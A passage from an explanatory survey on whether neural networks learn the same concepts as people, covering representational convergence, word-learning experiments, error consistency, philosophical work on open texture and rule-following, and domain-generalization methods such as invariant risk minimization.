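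Retrained copies have nearly the same held-out score, so they sit at about the same place along the line and differ only in how far they fall from it. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated photographs, a spread that could easily go unnoticed in a plot of models whose accuracy ranges from poor to excellent. Similarly, height predicts weight well across children of all ages, but it doesn't predict which of two equally tall children is heavier.

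The line also describes only how many mistakes a model makes, so two models with 80 percent accuracy could fail on entirely different pictures. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the agreement between pairs of networks on shifted data also follows a line. The networks still disagree, though by a predictable amount.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Models could also converge in their representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes from each input before it produces an answer. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the representations of different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn from pictures and others from text.

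Two networks may arrange their numbers quite differently, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network treats as similar. For each input i, let A_i be the k inputs whose representations are closest to it in one network, and let B_i be the k closest in the other. The similarity score is the average of

|A_i ∩ B_i| / k,

the share of nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers used pictures with captions. They gave the pictures to one model and the captions to the other, then checked whether a picture's neighbours matched its caption's neighbours.

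Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text were also more similar to vision models. They measured this similarity on 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia, as the average share of an item's 10 nearest neighbors that the two models had in common. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, although unrelated representations would score about 0.01. They left open whether this was weak similarity or strong similarity obscured by noise.

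"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect separately trained models to converge. Each additional task rules out some representations, a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best one, and a bias towards simple solutions favours the simplest of those that remain. If so, more varied training would shrink the set of models that perform nearly optimally, and a shared inductive bias would lead separate training runs to similar models within that set.

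They also described an idealized world in which certain training methods converge exactly. In that world, the similarity between two things a and b approaches, apart from a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. If each event has exactly one picture and one description, pictures and words have the same pattern of co-occurrence, so the two kinds of model learn the same similarities. Colours provide some support. Researchers can roughly recover the way people perceive colours as alike from how colours occur together in pictures, and also from how colour words occur together in text.

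Many concepts don't fit this ideal. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech, and consent is similarly hard to depict. Accurate statistics can also preserve a spurious cue. Cows and grass occur together, so a perfect model of co-occurrence would treat them as related. It could still tell them apart, but grass would be a useful cue for cows in every model that converged on these statistics.

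### Corrections and larger tests

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that a network's size can inflate similarity scores. Some measures compare the overall arrangement of the representations, and these give higher scores to networks that use more numbers to represent each input, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score high.

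Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeating the whole analysis many times. They took a threshold τ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceeded and calculated

corrected score = max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0],

where s is the original score and 1 is the highest possible. For one common measure of overall arrangement, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items were close together, but not on how far apart they were.

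In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that the agreement between vision and language models is coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 items, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other car. In a larger collection, a vision model may find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, the agreement score for the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

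*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that at least part of this fall in the score is an effect of scale, because ten neighbours in a larger collection are a stricter test. This is correct, and the score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours along with the size of the collection. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The stricter test therefore revealed a difference between learning from pictures and learning from text, as well as considerable convergence among models that learn from the same kind of data.

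Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models did not continue the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute some of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a broad knowledge test and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 when they cut the careful descriptions to a tenth of their length. Similarity did not correlate significantly with mathematical ability.

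With careful captions, the similarity between vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so their results restore the trend for coarse similarity and don't settle the disagreement over finer detail.

Similar architectures can evidently produce similar representations before training, so some similarity between models may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a measure of how similarly their representations are arranged overall, while trained ones scored 0.612. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the score also depends on which inputs researchers choose for the comparison. There is no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

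### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect machines to find the concepts that people use. It holds that a small summary of most physical systems captures everything about them that matters far away. A gas has a vast number of molecules, for example, but its temperature and pressure are enough to describe it for most purposes. The hypothesis also holds that a wide range of learners will discover the same summaries, and that everyday human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind.

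Wentworth and David Lorell later stated conditions under which two learners' summaries must match. Suppose the observations have two parts, X₁ and X₂. A summary is natural if the parts are independent once the summary is known and either part alone is enough to work out the summary. The bias of a coin nearly meets both conditions when X₁ and X₂ are two long series of tosses.

Suppose that two learners make the same predictions about the observations, and that their natural summaries are Λ and Λ′. Λ′ can be worked out from either part of the observations alone, and the two parts are independent given Λ. So, given Λ, Λ′ must be independent of itself. A variable is independent of itself only if it cannot vary, so Λ determines Λ′. By the same argument, Λ′ determines Λ, so the two summaries contain the same information.

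The conditions are demanding. The learners must already make the same predictions, but training data don't determine predictions about cases they lack. If every cow in the photographs stands on grass, a learner can infer the same summary from the animal's body or from the grass, and that summary could equally be "cow" or "animal on grass". Some concepts may also depend on a fact that leaves few traces, such as whether someone who signed an agreement understood its terms. The signature and a friendly conversation may look the same either way.

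The experiments on representations support the idea that different learners find similar coarse summaries. Apart from the results on colour, they provide little evidence that these summaries are human concepts.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts planetary orbits almost perfectly would also learn the law behind them. They trained a transformer, the kind of network used for language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

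The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. It found a different wrong formula each time, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on the distance or the sun's mass. The same search found the correct law for a model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

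This test may be harsh because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the sequences contained little information about m₁. But that can't fully explain the results, because three of the five formulas also left out the distance, which the positions reveal.

For models trained on the board game Othello, the top predicted next move was legal about 90 percent of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Different boards can allow the same moves, so the model did not have to distinguish those boards to predict moves.

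In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, and the model started with unrelated representations even for neighbouring intervals and never learned an accurate map of space. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates directly, added noise during training to stabilise the model's predictions, and varied how many past positions it could use.

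The table shows how well the best linear formula recovered physical quantities from the model's representations, measured by R².

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, the model represented the force, as in Newton's account. With 100, it represented the ellipse the planet follows, as in Johannes Kepler's earlier one. The orbits were the same, so the difference came from the architecture.

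The model with 100 positions also made better long-range predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the lower error would therefore have meant choosing the one that represented the force less accurately. If a passing object knocked a planet off course, a calculation based on force could continue from the new position and speed, but an ellipse fitted to the whole earlier path would be wrong. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model based on forces would generalize to radically new situations.

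### One picture from two networks

The two models in *From Kepler to Newton* still made somewhat different predictions. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that produced the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search in which networks evolved gradually without a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture.

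The evolved network had an orderly internal structure, in which changing a weight could vary a recognizable feature of the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network fractured and entangled, because it handled a single regularity through several disconnected mechanisms and mixed features that should have been independent. They compare it to code that someone has copied and pasted instead of writing a function and reusing it.

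Since the two networks gave the same output at every point, this difference could not cause them to disagree about an unfamiliar input, but it would matter if someone trained them further or changed their weights. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have the same problem, and that it could harm generalization where training examples are sparse, but their evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. Freeborn (2026) similarly argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that neural networks in general capture real patterns, but often in fragments that are reliable locally and only weakly connected.

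### From similar representations to the same answer

Similarity scores are averages, so, like held-out scores, they can be high even when models differ on rare inputs. Two models could represent cows in pastures very similarly but treat a cow on a beach quite differently.

Models with identical representations can still give different answers, because each model must also draw a boundary between the cases that fit a concept and those that don't. The 100 copies of BERT, for instance, started from the same pretrained weights but came to treat word order differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters represented their inputs similarly but reasoned differently.

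*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in the philosophy of mind. If an internal state responds to both real cows and plywood ones, it might represent cows and be wrong about the plywood ones, or it might correctly represent "cow or plywood cow". Finding the same state in another model doesn't show which of these it represents. The paper argues that researchers risk mistaking a spurious correlation for a shared concept unless they have some way to determine what a representation is about.

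Models with similar training data and architectures may also share errors, as the reward models did. Even if every model labelled the plywood cow "cow", people would still disagree.

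## How people extend concepts and how far they agree

To say that a model has misapplied a concept, we need to know how people would apply it. People also learn most words from examples that fit many meanings. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes a child who sees a Dalmatian run past and hears an adult say "dog". The word could mean dogs, Dalmatians, animals, spotted things or, in the style of Goodman's "grue", things that are dogs if first seen before next Monday and cats otherwise. Yet children of two or three can work out from a few examples roughly what such words cover, even though nobody systematically tells them what the words don't cover.

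### Three Dalmatians

Suppose an adult points to a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". A learner might guess that the word means "dog". The adult then calls two more Dalmatians feps. Both meanings still fit, but "Dalmatian" becomes more likely, because seeing only Dalmatians would be a suspicious coincidence if the word covered all dogs.

Xu and Tenenbaum explain this inference with the size principle. It assumes that the examples are a random sample of the things that the word covers. If a possible meaning h covers size(h) things, the probability of a set X of n examples is

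p(X | h) = [1/size(h)]ⁿ

when h covers all the examples, and zero otherwise. The learner multiplies this by the prior probability of h, which represents how plausible the meaning was beforehand.

For example, suppose there are 100 dogs, 10 of them Dalmatians, and a learner is deciding whether a word means "dog" or "Dalmatian". The learner at first thinks "dog" is 20 times as likely, because everyday nouns often name kinds at that level. Each Dalmatian given as an example has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow meaning and 1/100 under the broad one, so it shifts the odds toward "Dalmatian" by a factor of ten.

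| Dalmatians called "fep" | Odds of "dog" against "Dalmatian" | Probability that a poodle is a fep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| 3 | 1 to 50 | 2% |

Xu and Tenenbaum tested this account in three experiments with adults and children. Both groups narrowed a word's meaning after several examples of one subordinate kind, such as Dalmatians. They also became more willing to apply the word to a whole basic kind, such as dogs, after examples from several of its varieties. A learner that only tracks how often the word occurs with each feature would not narrow the meaning, because when every example is a Dalmatian, the features of dogs and those of Dalmatians occur with the word equally often.

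The size principle does not work without a prior. If the learner gave equal weight to every possible set of animals, the best meaning would always be the set containing only the examples, and the word would never apply to anything new. Xu and Tenenbaum gave their model a tree of nested categories built from people's similarity ratings. The model therefore explains how people choose between "dog" and "Dalmatian", but not why they don't consider grue-like meanings.

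The inference also depends on how the learner thinks someone chose the examples. If the adult simply named whichever animals walked past, three Dalmatians would say more about the neighbourhood than about the word. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, allow for intermediate views by giving each example the probability

(1 − θ)/N + θ/size(h),

where N is the number of things in the world and θ is the chance that the example was a deliberate draw from the concept. In the world of 1,000 animals, three Dalmatians leave the probability that a poodle is a fep at 95 percent if θ is 0, 77 percent if it is 0.01, 10 percent if it is 0.1, and 2 percent if it is 1.

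In two experiments with simple one-dimensional tasks, Navarro and colleagues found that most people behaved as if θ lay between the extremes, but its value varied widely between people. Two people could therefore start with the same expectations, see the same examples and still extend a word differently.

Children also use clues about what a speaker intends. Xu and Tenenbaum describe an experiment by Tomasello and Barton in which an adult said "Let's glip the doll", performed one action and said "Oops!", then performed another and said "There!" The children took "glip" to mean the second action. An ordinary image classifier receives a picture and a label but no clue about why someone chose that example.

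### Shape and other early preferences

Children bring inductive biases to word learning. Landau and colleagues found in 1988 that two-year-olds preferred to extend a new object name to things of the same shape rather than the same texture, size or colour. Adults likewise nearly always chose "cat" for an image of a cat with elephant skin, whereas ResNet-50 usually chose "elephant". Three-year-olds also assume that a new word refers to a whole object rather than a part. They extend a new word for a German shepherd to a poodle rather than to a bone.

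The preference for shape may be partly learned. In some models of word learning, attention shifts towards shape after many examples of object names that shape predicts well. Training on repainted pictures had a similar effect on ResNet-50. But shape can only be a default, because children also learn words such as "wood" and "plastic", which apply to things of any shape.

### Rules, similarity and human failures

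Thalmann and Schulz (2025) identify three mechanisms by which people generalize. The first is to apply a simple rule, such as "people with small noses belong to family A". The second is to judge a new object by its similarity to remembered ones. People tend to start with a rule and rely more on similarity as they see the same examples again. The third is to apply an abstract rule that does not depend on particular objects. Seven-month-old infants, for instance, can recognize the pattern ABA in a sequence of syllables they have never heard.

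People also fail in systematic ways. In an experiment by Vermaercke and colleagues, people and rats learned two ways of sorting stimuli. One depended on a single feature, and the other on combining two features in a way that no simple rule could capture. Both species learned both tasks equally well. On new stimuli, the rats did about as well as before in both tasks, but people did much worse in the two-feature task. Thalmann and Schulz conclude that people rely too heavily on rules.

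When people learn how one quantity depends on another, they similarly replace curves with straight lines. They also struggle to stop using a feature that used to matter, somewhat like Brown and Young's agents, which still favoured features of their first goal after training on a second. Practice at one memory task brings large gains in that task but little or none in very similar ones.

These are shortcuts in much the same sense as a network's, so human generalization is not a standard of correctness in general. Everyone could get the sorting experiment wrong because the researchers had decided the right answer. But how people use the word "cow" largely determines which things it covers, so a model that follows a simple rule people also follow has not misunderstood them.

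In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) trace differences in how people and machines generalize to differences in method. People tend to form sparse abstractions that they can combine and transfer by analogy, often with a causal explanation in mind. Statistical learning, which includes deep learning, extracts patterns from large amounts of data. Two other families of methods resemble parts of human thinking more closely. Knowledge-based systems use explicit rules that people can inspect and combine, but they work only in domains that someone can formalize. Instance-based methods compare a new case with stored ones, and depend on how the system represents the cases.

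These are broad contrasts, and large language models blur them because they can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt. Ilievski and colleagues add that people and machines can work together if they reach the same conclusions, even by different methods. Agreement on how to extend a concept likewise requires only the same conclusions. Different methods are a reason to expect different conclusions in some cases, but they don't show which cases.

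### Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

To find out whether two observers fail on the same pictures, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. Let c_obs be the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected share is

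c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

For two observers who are each 80 percent accurate, c_exp, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they are both right or both wrong on 84 percent of pictures, κ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means that they share no more errors than chance would produce.

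Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to the pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The networks they tested included CORnet-S, which was designed to resemble the primate visual system.

| Pair | Average error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

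The networks made very similar mistakes to one another but shared hardly any with people. In all three experiments with altered pictures, the mistakes of the 16 convolutional networks matched one another more closely than people's mistakes did. Agreement between separately trained models is therefore weak evidence that they have learned human concepts.

Some of the gap in the table comes from the choice of pictures, which were made to separate observers who classify by shape from those who classify by texture. But consistency between networks and people was also close to zero for line drawings. It was higher for silhouettes, where it rose with a network's accuracy on ImageNet.

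*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) points out another problem. Two observers with very different accuracies cannot have a high κ. If one is right 95 percent of the time and the other 55 percent, they can agree on at most 60 percent of pictures, which limits κ to about 0.12. People tend to be closer in accuracy to one another than to networks, so this limit alone would make people look more alike.

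The measure is also noisy. Even with 400 pictures, a typical margin of error spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in a later comparison of 52 networks. Klein and colleagues resampled the data from that comparison and found that people were still more consistent with one another than with the networks, but that many of the differences between networks were too small to distinguish from chance.

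Newer models have caught up with people in accuracy on some unfamiliar pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced distortions unlike those common on the web and compared models with people over 11,400 trials. The best models often did better than the best people, but error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, graded picture distortions by how much they lowered people's accuracy and excluded those that left people guessing. They divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, resembled people most consistently. Convolutional networks resembled people fairly well on mildly distorted pictures but diverged sharply on badly distorted ones. Vision transformers, which use the architecture of language models,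 were often more accurate on clear pictures but less like people on mildly distorted ones.

No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, so current chat models that accept pictures might do better. Xu and colleagues also compared the observers' wrong answers. On mildly distorted pictures, several models matched people's wrong labels almost as often as people matched each other's.

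Children make mistakes like those of adults despite less visual experience. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) reports that error consistency on distorted pictures averaged 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between models and people. This suggests that people acquire much of their shared way of recognizing objects early, but the result can't separate the contributions of biology and experience.

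All these results are only indirect evidence about concepts. Someone who mistakes a blurred cow for a horse still understands the word "cow" and would change the answer on seeing a clearer picture. Different errors show that observers use different features, which makes them more likely to disagree about unusual cases. A direct test would use clear pictures of unusual things, such as the plywood cow.

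### Teaching networks which things are alike

People group things at several levels. They see a Dalmatian as close to a poodle, less close to a cat, and far from a chair. Vision networks capture some of these levels poorly. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained one model to imitate human judgements of similarity and used it to adjust the representations of other pretrained networks. The adjusted networks matched people's judgements better and also did better on some unfamiliar pictures.

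This suggests that part of the difference comes from information that ordinary labels lack. For example, the label "Dalmatian" doesn't indicate that Dalmatians are more like cats than like chairs. But similarity alone doesn't determine where a concept's boundary lies.

*Aligned Machine* (2026) reports that the best text-only model for measuring similarity matched people's judgments on less than 70 percent of comparisons. Models that handle both pictures and text generally matched them on less than 57 percent. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. If people split 70 to 30 on every comparison, a model that always gave the majority's answer would match their judgments only 70 percent of the time.

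### How many concepts one word can have

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues measured how much people's concepts differ. They asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each person answered 36 questions about a single animal or politician, then answered them all again. People gave the same answer both times in 88 percent of cases, so their answers were not just guesses.

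Marti and colleagues used a statistical model to group people who gave similar answers. The model favored fewer groups unless people differed by more than the inconsistency in their individual answers could explain. This analysis produced 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. The researchers then estimated how many versions they had missed, using a method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. They concluded that at least ten to thirty versions of each common concept exist in the population.

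Two people chosen at random had the same version of an animal concept between 14 and 70 percent of the time, depending on the animal. For politicians, the range was 13 to 33 percent. People were mostly unaware of this and expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even about answers that almost nobody else gave.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether words such as "smart" or "majestic" applied to the same animals and politicians. Their answers formed similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Some of that disagreement may be about the meaning of "graceful" rather than about seals.

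The results of both experiments show that people associate different things with a word, but not that they apply it to different things. Participants were not asked which animals are finches, and two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a penguin or a whale and still pick out exactly the same birds as finches.

The linguist William Labov tested more directly how people apply words by varying the height and width of containers and asking people to name them. People largely agreed about typical cups and disagreed more about unusual ones. They could also call the same container a bowl or a vase, depending on whether he suggested that it held soup or flowers. McCloskey and Glucksberg later found that people also disagreed more about atypical cases in other categories.

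Unfamiliar cases are often atypical, so people are likely to agree less about the same cases for which training data give a model the least guidance. This doesn't always happen, because an unfamiliar case can still be typical. A cow on a beach, for example, is rare in photographs but is still a typical cow.

Sometimes an institution settles how a concept applies for a particular purpose. In 1893 the US Supreme Court followed ordinary usage and ruled that tomatoes were vegetables under a tax law, although botanists class them as fruits. A model trained on botany textbooks and another trained on recipes could classify tomatoes differently, yet both could have learned a real human concept.

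### Cases that nobody foresaw

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that, in some possible cases, the existing use of a word does not determine whether it applies. Suppose a creature looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. People might say that it is a cat with extraordinary properties or that it was never a cat, and their earlier use of "cat" would not settle which description is correct.

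Waismann called this open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. A word such as "heap" is vague because people already hesitate over ordinary cases, and they could reduce the vagueness by agreeing on a number of grains. "Gold" has a precise chemical definition, but people might find a substance that passes every test for gold and emits a new kind of radiation. People could add a rule for that case, but no list of rules could cover every case, because nobody can foresee them all.

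The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but the people who wrote it may never have considered electric toy cars. A judge deciding whether the rule covers them can look at its purpose, which may have been to keep the park quiet or to keep it safe. Those purposes could lead to different answers, so the judge may have to choose as well as interpret.

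Consent probably has open texture too. A patient might let researchers use a tissue sample for any future purpose, including ones that nobody can yet describe. Past examples of consent mostly involved acts that people could describe at the time, so those examples leave it unclear how much the patient needs to understand for the agreement to count as consent.

Open texture is easy to exaggerate. Most of Waismann's cases are bizarre, and ordinary speakers may never encounter one. People also often agree on cases they hadn't planned for, as when they began to call electronic messages "mail". An unforeseen case may therefore have an obvious answer, and only a survey or later usage can show whether it does.

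### What makes one way of going on correct

If a more radical argument is right, even ordinary cases have no settled answer. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to count in twos and does so correctly up to 1,000, then continues 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The pupil believes this is the same procedure as before. Everything the pupil wrote during the lessons fits both the teacher's rule and the rule of adding two up to 1,000 and four after that.

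Saul Kripke developed this into a sceptical argument in 1982. Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defined an operation called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

In Kripke's example, a person asked for 68 + 57 answers 125. A sceptic replies that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" the person always meant "quus", an operation that fits all the person's past answers as well as addition does. The sceptic is asking what fact could make it true that the person meant addition, whereas Goodman's riddle concerns which prediction the evidence supports.

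Even if the person was disposed to answer 125 all along, that doesn't show that 125 is what they ought to answer, because a disposition only describes what someone would say. People are also disposed to make mistakes in long sums, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. A written instruction doesn't help either, because its words are open to the same doubt.

In Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein gives up the search for such a fact about one person. We say that someone means addition if their answers agree with other people's often enough, and a community can correct a pupil whose answers don't. Wittgenstein emphasized that this practice depends on training and shared natural reactions. After similar lessons, nearly all pupils continue with 1,002 without first ruling out every alternative.

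Comparing a model with people requires only that people's answers be regular enough for us to know what most of them would say, as they are in arithmetic and in identifying cows. It doesn't require a theory of meaning in which agreement is the same as correctness. Critics have a serious objection to that theory, since a whole community could make the same mistake.

A machine may lack some of what produces this regularity. Language models learn from an enormous record of human practice, but they don't have human bodies or childhoods, so they could continue a practice differently in cases the record doesn't cover. Children's mistakes resemble adults' from early on, which fits the idea that shared human nature partly produces the regularity. This doesn't show that a machine needs the same nature, because enough examples of the practice could lead a different learner to the same answers.

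### When a different answer is a mistake

If nearly everyone calls the animal on the beach a cow and a model doesn't, the model is wrong, because the only standard that matters for the word is how people use it. Developers can measure this kind of error by asking people and can correct it with more examples.

When people disagree about what to call something, no single answer can match them all. Suppose that 60 percent of people call a container a cup and 40 percent call it a bowl. Two people chosen at random agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time, but a model that always answers "cup" matches 60 percent of people. The model would agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even though it never gives the answer that 40 percent of them give. A better comparison would test whether the model's stated uncertainty matches the split, whether its answers change with context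 as people's do, and whether it can identify which group's usage applies.

In cases of open texture, there may be no existing answer for a model to match. The model's answer then extends the concept, as a judge's ruling does, and people may later accept or reject it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's work on human-like philosophy addresses the separate question of what they would accept after careful thought. A model can still fail in these cases by contradicting itself, ignoring reasons that people consider relevant, or presenting a choice as an established fact. If many people use the same model, its answer may also settle the case before they have discussed it.

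## Attempts to make models learn the intended rule

When a change to training makes a model learn the intended rule, the change is a clue to what the original data lacked. Researchers have tried many changes, which need different amounts of extra information. Some require only a record of where each example came from, while others require labels for the misleading cue or a person who can judge unfamiliar cases. Researchers usually compare these methods with ordinary training, which pools all the examples and minimizes the average loss.

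### Training across several environments

Developers usually shuffle together examples from different sources. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that this destroys useful information. Suppose that 80 percent of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90 percent in another. The link between cows and grass varies by country, while the link between cows and cow-shaped bodies stays the same. A learner that kept the two sets of photographs separate could rely on the stable link. Arjovsky and colleagues call each source an environment, and they call their method for learning stable links invariant risk minimization (IRM).

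They illustrate the problem with three quantities:

X₁ = noise with variance v,
Y = X₁ + more noise with variance v,
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

The task is to predict Y from one of its causes, X₁, and one of its effects, X₂. The variance v is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The table shows the weights that predict best in each.

| Inputs used | v = 10 | v = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
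| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.091 for X₁, 0.909 for X₂ | 0.048 for X₁, 0.952 for X₂ |

Ordinary training relies mostly on X₂, because it is the better predictor. When v is 10, the average squared error is 10 with X₁ alone and about 0.9 with both. But if X₂ later stops being related to Y, as a broken sensor's reading might, the predictions can be wrong by any amount. Of the three rules, only the one using X₁ alone has the same best weight in both environments.

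IRM looks for a representation Φ of the input such that a single classifier on top of it is the best one in every environment. This is hard to compute exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty to the error R_e in each environment e and minimizes

Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)²].

Here w multiplies the predictor's output. If making the output slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the penalty applies. The penalty would always apply to a rule that used only X₂, because no single weight is best in both environments.

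Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with IRM and seven other methods on seven image datasets. They trained 45,900 networks and tested each on an environment left out of its training. Average accuracy was 67.0 percent for ordinary training, 66.0 percent for IRM and 67.2 percent for the best method. On camera-trap photos from new locations, ordinary training scored 47.2 percent and IRM 47.9 percent.

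IRM did much better on only one collection, the coloured digits, and only under one condition. Every method has settings, such as λ, that someone must choose. The table shows average accuracy on the digits for three ways of choosing them.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
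| Examples from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM had a clear lead only when the researchers chose its settings with labelled examples from the test environment, which a developer would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that the other methods might help, but point out that each assumes a different kind of stability between environments, and that nobody can test the assumption in advance.

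The practical version of IRM is part of the reason. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that it can miss the stable rule even in very simple problems, and can then do worse than ordinary training. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) describes another difficulty, using an artificial version of the cows and camels in which the animal's signal is a hundredth the size of the background's. With enough background features, a model can fit every training example from the background alone. Its training error is then zero in every environment, so a penalty based on that error can't detect that the model relies on the background.

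With any method of this kind, a rule that is stable across the training environments may still fail in another. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that nobody can verify stability across all environments without further assumptions. If every cow in every country stood on grass, "animal on grass" would be as stable as "cow". Environment labels can therefore expose a cue whose reliability varies, but they can't show which of two equally stable rules is the intended one.

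Ordinary training did well in these tests partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network and randomly altered the training pictures, for instance by cropping them, changing their colours or turning some grey. They describe such alterations as a way to remove features. Randomizing colour builds in a person's judgement that colour doesn't matter, so ordinary training also used information that the labels lacked.

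Later comparisons found similar results, with some exceptions. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports that no special training objective significantly beat ordinary training. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) used the environment differently, by giving networks a description of each picture's style, such as "a pencil sketch". The descriptions usually helped with unfamiliar styles but made little difference to the largest pretrained models.

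Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on data that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They call the gains from specialized methods marginal, which understates some of their results. For motor faults under new operating conditions, ordinary training scored 69.9 percent and the best method 78.2. For actions filmed in an unfamiliar kitchen, the best method using video and sound raised accuracy from 59.8 to 64.9 percent. But that method scored slightly below ordinary training on the motors, so a developer would not have known which method to pick. A network trained on the new operating conditions themselves identified 99.9 percent of the motor faults, so the best specialized method closed less than a third of the gap between ordinary training and that score.

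### Labelling the misleading cue

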